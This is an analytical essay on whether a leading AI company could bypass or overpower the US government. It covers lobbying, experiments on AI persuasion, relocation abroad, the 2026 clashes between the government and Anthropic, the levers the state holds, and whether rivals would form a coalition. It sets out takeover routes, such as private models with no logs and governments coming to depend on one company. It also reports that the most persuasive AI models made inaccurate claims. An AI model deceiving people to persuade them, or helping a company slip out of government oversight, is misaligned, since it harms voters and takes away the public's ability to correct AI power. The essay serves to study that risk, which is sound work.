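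Voters' dislike of the industry explains these results better than a shortage of money does. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and candidates could win votes by attacking it. The two networks together spent about $117 million, which is roughly 15 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its latest rate. A much richer company would face the same dislike, and its spending might make it worse.

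Mukunda thinks the industry gained something from New York anyway, because every American politician now knows that the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. It is also easier to stop a law with money than to pass one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a company that can keep the support of 41 senators can block one. The East India Company's allies in Parliament won it similar delays, which helped it little in the end, but in an intelligence explosion a company might need only a year's delay.

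This is still ordinary lobbying with more money. Congress could pass the law whenever it chose, and voters can replace members of Congress every two years. The lobbying would become a bypass if nobody could win an election without the company's support, and the 2026 results are strong evidence that the United States is far from that point.

### What the persuasion experiments found

A company whose AI could change voters' minds directly would have less use for campaign donations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this, in which 76,977 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 AI models. Each person rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 policy issues, using a scale from 0 to 100. The model then argued for one side, for nine minutes on average, and the person rated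 the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. These figures are average movements along a scale, so they don't mean that a tenth of voters would switch parties. Many people had also probably thought very little about the policies discussed.

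The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Instructing them to give plenty of information worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which people often fear most, added less than half a point. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

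In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. Each figure is the shift in agreement compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

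| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

Speed explains most of the AI's advantage. It wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours using a coaching tool to study how it argued.

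When the team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had become too small to detect. Even 1.9 points might matter in a close contest, since about 43,000 votes in three states decided the US presidential election of 2020. But a company that wanted lasting support would have to keep talking to people. These experiments used paid survey-takers, and most people don't volunteer for long political arguments.

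In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. If that trend held, a model trained with a million times more computing power would gain less than ten points, making it about twice as persuasive as the average model in the study. That would be a large effect for a nine-minute conversation, but far short of controlling what people think. The trend might not hold, though. Among models that AI companies had trained with their own methods, size made no reliable difference, and two versions of the same OpenAI model differed by 3.5 points. A superintelligence might also find a more persuasive method than presenting many facts, and experiments on today's models can't rule that out.

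The experiments also provide little evidence about officials. A company that wanted to change government policy might need to persuade 50 people rather than 50 million, and it would have better access to them. A minister who has taken the same AI's advice every day for two years, mostly with good results, is in a very different position from a stranger in a short online chat. The small effect of tailoring is only partly reassuring here.

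AI persuasion could go beyond ordinary lobbying if one company supplied most of the advocates. Today each side hires its own. As Hackenburg and Wagner's team point out, if both sides of a campaign used the same company's AI, the company could favor one side by deciding which positions its models would argue for. If another good chatbot existed, voters could undo this by switching to it, and researchers could expose the bias by comparing answers. There is no evidence in the experiments that the effect would be permanent.

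### Leaving the country

A company could also try to leave the country. Singh and Reuel note that AI firms can deter strict regulation by threatening to move abroad, especially in countries that depend on the industry. Technology contributed 17.7% of Singapore's GDP in 2024, for example. Companies have long made such threats, and Standard Oil moved its legal home to New Jersey for friendlier law. Actually moving is harder for an AI company, because it would have to take its chips along or buy new ones. OpenAI and its partners announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, but they needed the US government's permission to bring in American chips.

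Some investors have tried to create places with friendlier law instead. In 2013 Honduras allowed special zones with their own taxes, rules and courts, and an American company opened one, Próspera, on the island of Roatán. The Honduran congress repealed the law in 2022. The company then claimed nearly $11 billion, about a third of Honduras's annual output, before an international tribunal. Honduras's supreme court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024, but Próspera kept operating. A small company had made it very expensive for a poor country to enforce its own decision. But it did so mainly by using a trade treaty that states had signed, so it still depended on other governments.

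The sea offers less protection. In 2019 the Thai navy seized a floating cabin off Phuket where an American investor and his partner had been living. They said it was outside Thailand's waters.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to supervise them. A satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the country that registered it, so an American data centre in orbit would still be under American law. In January 2026, SpaceX had to ask US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. Companies in space also depend on governments because rockets take off from the ground and satellites need radio frequencies that governments assign. Starlink's early terms of service declared Mars a free planet over which no government on Earth had authority, but that clause will matter only if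 somebody can live on Mars without supplies from Earth.

A company that leaves one state therefore usually ends up inside another. The greater danger might be a move to a small country that welcomes it. A company with superintelligence could be worth many times more than that country's economy, and could probably get whatever laws it wanted there. It would then have a friendly government, with embassies and a vote at the United Nations, without using force. The company would have bypassed the host government, but its old home state could still ban its products, seize whatever it had left behind and press other countries to do the same. The company would also still need customers, and nearly all the rich ones live under large governments.

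### A state that no longer needs its citizens

A government can also lose interest in its citizens even if no company tries to defeat it. Carvalho argues that rulers and the rich have always needed other people to work, fight and invent. That need helped to produce reforms such as public schools, because an educated population made a country richer and stronger. He thinks that if AI and robots did the work and the fighting, elites would have a reason to undo such reforms and no reason to replace them with something like a guaranteed income.

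*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to take part. If AI becomes cheaper than human workers in one job after another, each employer has good reason to switch. Wages then shrink, taxes come increasingly from the profits of AI, and voters lose the leverage they had from being able to strike or refuse to pay taxes, even though no AI has rebelled. AI also makes it easier to watch them and put down protests. Elections might continue but have less and less effect on what the government does.

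The change in taxation would be large, since about 85% of US federal revenue now comes from income taxes on individuals and payroll taxes, and only around a tenth from taxes on company profits. The closest existing comparison is with countries that depend on oil revenue. Michael Ross reported in 2001, using data on 113 countries, that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and concluded in 2011 that oil income did not generally make countries less democratic. Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. The comparison therefore supports the claim that money from elsewhere makes it easier for a government to ignore people who already have little power over it, which is a weaker claim than Carvalho's. The effect could be stronger in an automated state, though, because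 it might not need the soldiers and police officers that oil states still need.

Most of this argument would apply just as well if 20 companies shared the AI profits. The number of companies matters mainly when one company pays most of the taxes and the government dares not upset it, as with Union Minière in Katanga. But the oil states are counterexamples. Saudi Arabia lived on income from a few foreign oil firms and still bought them out. A government that no longer needs its citizens could become more dangerous to them and still be able to control the company, as long as the soldiers or machines that enforce its orders are its own. The remedies are also mostly political, such as giving citizens a share of the profits while their votes still count, and keeping people in the police and the courts.

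### What the company needs from the government

An AI company also depends on its government, which is the best reason to doubt that any of these routes would work in its home country. It needs permission to build, a connection to the power grid, customers who can pay and courts that will uphold its contracts. Singh and Reuel cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, more than double what they used when the forecast came out. They suggest that a state could make a company comply by cutting it off from the grid, or just by threatening to. Even while Anthropic was resisting the government, it relied on a federal judge to protect it from the Pentagon's blacklisting.

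The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that trade gives one country power over another when the other would find it harder to do without the trade. By that reasoning, the side that could hold out longer after a break has more power, and today that is clearly the US government. Anthropic has about $70 billion of bills due within a year and probably could not survive many months with its accounts frozen and its electricity cut off. Federal agencies would lose a very good tool and go back to OpenAI, Google or their own staff.

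The answer would change if the government handed the company work that can't stop. A company with a month's cash could outlast a government whose air defences would fail within hours without the company. Threatening to cut the company's electricity would then be a poor option, because doing so would also shut down the government's own systems. The company could reach this position without getting richer or breaking any law, because officials would hand over the work themselves, one contract at a time, and each contract might look like a good deal.

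## What power do governments hold over AI companies today?

The US government does not yet depend heavily on any AI company, and in 2026 it clashed twice with Anthropic, one of the leading ones. In June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two best models, and Anthropic obeyed within hours. In a longer dispute, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, lost military business as a result, and still hasn't agreed.

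### The export order of June 2026

Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model for finding security flaws. Fable 5 was a version for the general public that the company had blocked from hacking tasks. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past some of the blocks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the jailbreak with officials before the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power.

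The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Business Standard, Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump invited AI companies to show the government their best models before release, but ruled out compulsory licensing |
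| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, evening | Anthropic disabled both models for all customers |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials |
| 26 June | Commerce let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, but not Fable 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the order |
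| 1 July | Fable 5 was due back worldwide |

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it blocked everyone. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

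Anthropic obeyed the order but argued in public that the government was wrong. According to its statement, officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said other companies' models could find the same flaws, and that if such a jailbreak justified recalling a model, nobody could release a new one. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. David Sacks, speaking for the administration, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. Outsiders couldn't easily tell who was right. Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) pointed out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost all the public information was second-hand, and that much of it came from people with a stake in the matter.

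Lutnick relied on two export rules. The 2018 act lets Commerce temporarily control new technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce's regulations let it demand a licence where a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers doubted that either rule authorised the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled product. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Anthropic itself negotiated.

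In return for the withdrawal of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on what Lutnick called "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models (Mint, *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*). Anthropic was already monitoring Fable for attacks, so the promise about future releases was probably the largest concession. Lutnick also kept the right to bring the controls back. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't ideal.

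### The Pentagon dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, or about 26 hours of the company's revenue at its latest rate. The military could use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

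The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an ultimatum that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei on 24 February 2026. Amodei had three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on military supplies, to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

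Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which hold military contracts and supply Anthropic with computing power, so it might have crippled Anthropic. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

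Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerned an "adversary" who might sabotage military systems, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. By then the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

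The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority did not require bad intent, because the law in this case covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The dissenting judge would have required bad intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

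Part of the majority's reasoning also applies to secret loyalties. Once the Pentagon had installed Claude on its own systems, Anthropic could not see what the military typed, alter the model or switch it off. The majority thought Anthropic could still be a risk, because the way it trained Claude might limit what the military could do later. The evidence for this was weak. One agency had found that Claude refused some of its researchers' questions, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The general point is still sound, because a military that runs its own copy of a model has to trust whoever trained it.

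Thayer (2026) makes the best case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but if it becomes essential to military operations, the Pentagon needs to know that the company won't restrict lawful uses. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials is more worried about the Pentagon's power, and told the appeals court that its ruling would threaten all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

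Lin's injunction and the other designation are both still in force in early December 2026, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts but can't order its contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court has not announced a decision, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to grant the rehearing because the full court has reversed its panels' rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

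The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a risk, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. But Anthropic had reached a market value of over $1 trillion without the Pentagon's approval. The government had stopped buying from the company and tried to scare away other customers, and neither made the company give in.

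### The other levers

The table lists the main powers that American authorities have over AI companies, including the power to require export licences, which the Commerce Department used in June. Some of these powers belong to states, cities or counties.

| Lever | Main legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | May not reach products that the company doesn't already make |
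| Break-up | Sherman Act of 1890, Clayton Act of 1914 | Takes years |
| Arrest and prosecution | Laws on hacking, fraud and seditious conspiracy | Needs evidence of a crime |
| Licences | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | No general federal licence to train or run AI |
| Chips | Export rules, Defense Production Act | Doesn't affect chips already installed |
| Land | Local zoning, building and air-quality permits | Mostly stops new building |
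| Electricity | State utility laws, emergency powers | Some sites have their own generators |
| Seizure of data centres | Court warrants, Selective Service Act of 1948, or a new law | Copies of the model may be elsewhere |

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company accept a government order and fill it before anyone else's. In 2020 Trump used it to make General Motors build ventilators. Lawyers disagree about whether a president could use it to make Anthropic train a version of Claude without limits, which would be a new product. Refusing an order under the act is punishable by up to a year in prison, but the maximum fine is only $10,000. Congress has to renew the act's main powers from time to time, which gives companies a chance to lobby against them.

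Antitrust law is slow, and it allows a company to dominate its market if it got there by making a better product. A company far ahead in AI would say it had done that. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. Nearly five years later, a judge who had ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist declined to make it sell its web browser, partly because new AI products had brought more competition.

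Police can act within hours under criminal law, since they need only convince a judge that there is good reason to suspect a crime. Plotting to overthrow the government by force is seditious conspiracy, which carries up to 20 years in prison. But a company might commit no crime if it bypassed the government by winning contracts and making officials dependent on it. Arresting the chief executive wouldn't stop the AI either, which could keep following its last instructions until somebody shut it down.

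A government can slow a growing AI company by cutting off its supply of new chips. The US Commerce Department can refuse export licences for chips going to data centres abroad, and the Defense Production Act might let the president send scarce chips to other buyers at home. Neither power would disable the chips a company already has, but cutting off their electricity could. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator disconnect large new data centres in a power emergency. Federal emergency powers over the grid are less useful for this, because Congress designed them mainly to keep power flowing. Some companies also generate their own electricity. Elon Musk's xAI installed gas turbines at its Memphis site, though the turbines need a gas pipeline and a county air permit.

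The government could also send people to seize an AI company's buildings. When Truman seized the steel mills without authority from Congress, the Supreme Court noted that other laws did allow seizures under certain conditions. One is the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. The act is still in force, but no court has decided whether an AI model is an article the government can order under it. Congress could also pass a new law allowing such seizures.

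Armed police could seize a data centre today without much difficulty, since only a few private guards protect it and its owners would expect to contest the seizure in court rather than by force. Running it afterwards would be harder. When Truman seized the steel mills, the companies' own presidents managed them for the government, but an AI company's engineers might resign. A government that only wanted to stop the AI could do so without the engineers, but it would have to find every copy, and the file that contains a large model fits on a few hard drives.

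State prosecutors and foreign regulators also have power over AI companies. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that its inadequate safeguards had made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable. Since August the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. A company that had won over the White House would still face these authorities, although none of them could easily enter an American data centre if the federal government objected.

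### Would a stronger company have obeyed?

The June order can be read as evidence that the state is in charge. Anthropic withdrew its best products from customers on a Friday night because of a letter. Lutnick didn't need a court order or a clear legal basis, and the company didn't wait to see whether he would carry out his threats. OpenAI then held back a model without receiving an order. By contrast, the East India Company's directors bargained with Parliament for years over demands that cost them less relative to their business.

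But obeying was plainly Anthropic's best choice. It had filed confidentially to go public, and investors would not have bought into a company whose executives faced prison. It called the order a misunderstanding and hoped to get its models back soon. Those models were far from superintelligent and could not have protected it from the consequences of refusing. The government also relented. It withdrew the whole order after 18 days without imposing a fine, and its own agencies wanted to use Mythos.

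AI companies obey governments today because they need courts, customers and investors, and a government can cut off their access to them. Their obedience is therefore poor evidence of how a company would act if it no longer needed them. A better test would be an order that threatened a company's survival, such as a demand to hand over its models permanently, but no government has tried one.

The order also let Anthropic's American staff go on using the models, though it cut off customers and foreign employees. In Cotra's worst case, a company keeps its best AI to itself and uses it to do research or design weapons, so a ban on sales would do little to restrain it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that export controls were built for goods that cross borders, while these models stay on American servers and only access to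 them crosses. If only the company that made a model uses it, neither the model nor access to it crosses a border.

The two disputes suggest that governments can more easily stop a company from doing something than make it do something. The Commerce Department got a shutdown in one evening, while the Pentagon has failed for a year to get two sentences removed from a contract. This favors governments if they know which actions to stop, because preventing a takeover mostly requires stopping a company from acting.

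### What officials can see inside the companies

Governments know much less about the models that companies use internally than about the ones they sell. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests leading models before release, but under voluntary agreements. Trump's June order is also voluntary, and gives officials up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. Both arrangements concern models that companies plan to release, so a company might have no reason to show anyone a model it planned to use only internally.

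Anthropic voluntarily told senior officials about Mythos before any outsiders could use it, and it chose what to tell them. METR's staff got a much closer look in the autumn, but METR is a private nonprofit, and Anthropic redacted the public report.

In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required companies to report when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A president could probably restore it quickly. Even without it, investigators can demand documents from a company they already suspect.

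California now has the most direct rule. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But the companies write the summaries themselves, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The EU's powers mostly depend on a model being on the European market, and the preamble to its AI Act suggests that a model a company uses only internally can fall outside the rules.

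Without the company's help, officials can learn a data centre's size from satellite pictures and its electricity use from the utility. But they couldn't tell from either whether the company was using the chips to answer customers' questions or to design drones. They would need to know how much computing power the company was keeping for itself, what the AI was working on, and whether anyone could give it orders without leaving a record. In Kastner's scenario, the chief executive's private model had no logs, so even an honest employee might have had nothing to report.

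More information would help only if officials could judge it. Hoefer doubts that government agencies know enough to decide whether a model lets an attacker do something new, since that requires up-to-date knowledge of every other model in the world. Checking whether a model can do anything dangerous is much easier, but nearly every leading model can, so that test would justify restricting almost all of them.

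### Acting too late, or being unable to act

If a government waits for proof, it may act too late. Hoefer notes that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and the same is true of a company's drones once they are built. But acting early means acting on weak evidence, as Commerce did in June over a jailbreak that may have been trivial, and judges may overturn the decision. Judge Lin was unimpressed that the Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo, which Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. Officials who lose such a case might hesitate to act early the next time.

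Courts would probably defer more to the government if it could show real danger, since the Washington appeals court deferred to the military even though the evidence against Anthropic was weak. Getting officials to agree on what the danger was would take longer than persuading the courts, and the company's AI might be far better than the government's at writing arguments against acting.

Even if officials knew everything in time, dependence on a company's AI could stop them from acting. Trump told the Pentagon in February to stop using Anthropic's Claude within six months, but in September it was still moving its classified work to other suppliers' models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon had used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, though it called Anthropic a threat to national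 security. Anthropic kept the service going and had offered to help with the switch. A hostile supplier might have refused to help, leaving the military to fight with a model it no longer trusted or do without one.

Seven months is a long time to take to replace a supplier when good alternatives are available. Hegseth could threaten Amodei in February because the Pentagon had many other vendors, as he told Amodei at their meeting.

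## Would rival companies and foreign states stop the leader?

The Pentagon had other vendors because no AI company is far ahead of the rest. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A company that wanted to overpower its government would have to deal with these rivals, its own suppliers and foreign states, some of which have nuclear weapons.

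### How close the leaders are

Which company leads depends on the test. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable scored 65, but only at its maximum effort setting. The leaders tie at 62 at a more reasonable setting, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of valuable work such as chip design and trading, but found it bad at software engineering. Astra and Fable also top Epoch AI's benchmark index. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model could do Epoch's own work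 to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a closed model on public sale had the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

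Most other estimates are longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give one for cybersecurity, which matters more in a takeover than most other skills. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports one from the UK's AI Security Institute. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

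| Estimate | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026, best model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026, best American model (Amazon's Ergo) | 6 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

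All these figures compare models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap that matters for a takeover is between the best models inside each company, and no outsider has measured it.

One company could pull far ahead only if AI sped up its research much more than its rivals'. That is hard while companies sell their best AI. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Engineers at rival companies can buy it, although OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to build competing models. A company could instead keep its best research AI to itself, as Cotra fears, and pay for the chips by selling an older model, as Anthropic did while it held back Mythos.

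Anthropic told investors in a 2023 pitch that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). At the end of 2026, at least three companies could claim to have the best model, and a free model was about three months behind. The prediction has not come true so far, though it may have been early.

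### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Water is the usual example, since a second set of pipes under every street would be wasteful. AI looks similar in one respect, because training a leading model is very expensive and copying the trained model costs almost nothing.

But a water pipe lasts for decades, while a leading AI model may lose its place within weeks. The number of firms that can survive depends on how the cost of staying at the frontier compares with what customers will pay. Suppose AI companies together have $100 billion a year left from customers' payments after covering the cost of answering their questions. If each company must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier, the market can support five. If that cost rises to $60 billion and nothing else changes, it can support only one. So the danger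 of a monopoly grows if training costs rise faster than sales.

AI companies compete strongly on price. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each cut the price of their best model by 20%, to $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI said its model beat Anthropic's on one test at about 5% of the cost per task, although OpenAI ran Anthropic's model at its maximum setting. Meta sells a model for repetitive work at ten cents per million input tokens. This competition makes it hard for any company to charge monopoly prices today. A long price war could still leave fewer companies, because those with the least money would drop out first.

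Rivals can also copy the leader through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, and several of China's leading labs deny that it explains their progress. Whatever the explanation, rivals have caught up before. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and by December a free Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, had nearly the same combined score on four benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*.

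Copying leading models may be getting harder. Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened their defences against distillation, and the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that China's lag could grow to nine months. American officials want China to fall further behind, but that would weaken some of the competitors that now keep an American leader in check. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed companies could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. The leader's advantage would keep growing if better models attracted more users and their feedback improved the models further.

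Employees also carry ideas between companies when they change jobs. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce contracts that ban employees from joining a competitor. This movement of staff has probably done a lot to keep any one company from getting far ahead. It will do less as AI systems take over the research, because they can't leave to work for a competitor.

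Overall, the evidence points to a handful of companies rather than one. Interconnects counts four serious providers of closed models. It also observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so cheap open models keep improving but never fully catch up.

### Who would join a coalition?

Suppliers could withhold what a leading AI company needs, and rivals could help the government check its power. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. Both could stop the leader's growth, but neither could switch off the chips it already has. Cloud companies could act faster by cutting off computing power that the leader rents. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google. Rival AI companies could give the government an AI nearly as good as the leader's,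 which the government would need to inspect the leader's models and defend its own computers.

Suppliers also know things about an AI company that officials don't. The export order of June 2026 came after Amazon's researchers found a flaw, although Amazon may not have wanted the order.

The open letter on open-weight models is weak evidence of a coalition against Anthropic, though *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* counts it as an early move against the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the letter, which urged Washington in the summer of 2026 not to restrict such models. Google and OpenAI signed, and Anthropic was the only leading developer that refused, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. But signing a letter requires no sacrifice, and Nvidia profits whenever more companies run their own models. The companies also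 change partners from one issue to the next. A few days after the open-weight letter, more than 1,100 AI employees, including people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, joined Anthropic in supporting the letter on pacing AI development.

Financial ties could delay a real coalition against the leader. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would immediately lose a huge customer, while everyone else shared the benefit. Each supplier therefore has a reason to wait for another to act first.

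American law could further delay a joint response by rival companies. Competitors that agree not to deal with another company risk breaking the Sherman Act, which the government used against Standard Oil. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve such agreements and protect the companies from antitrust suits. The government approved one for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but it took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared an emergency. A delay of that length might be too long during an intelligence explosion.

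History gives little reason to assume that weaker powers will unite in time. In 2007 the political scientist William Wohlforth and his colleagues published eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years of relations between states, and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. In ancient China, states threatened by the kingdom of Qin repeatedly allied against it. Qin broke up the alliances with bribes and separate deals, and by 221 BC it had conquered all six of its main rivals. An AI company could likewise offer cheap access to its best model to the first opponent to leave the coalition.

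### Would foreign states sabotage the leader?

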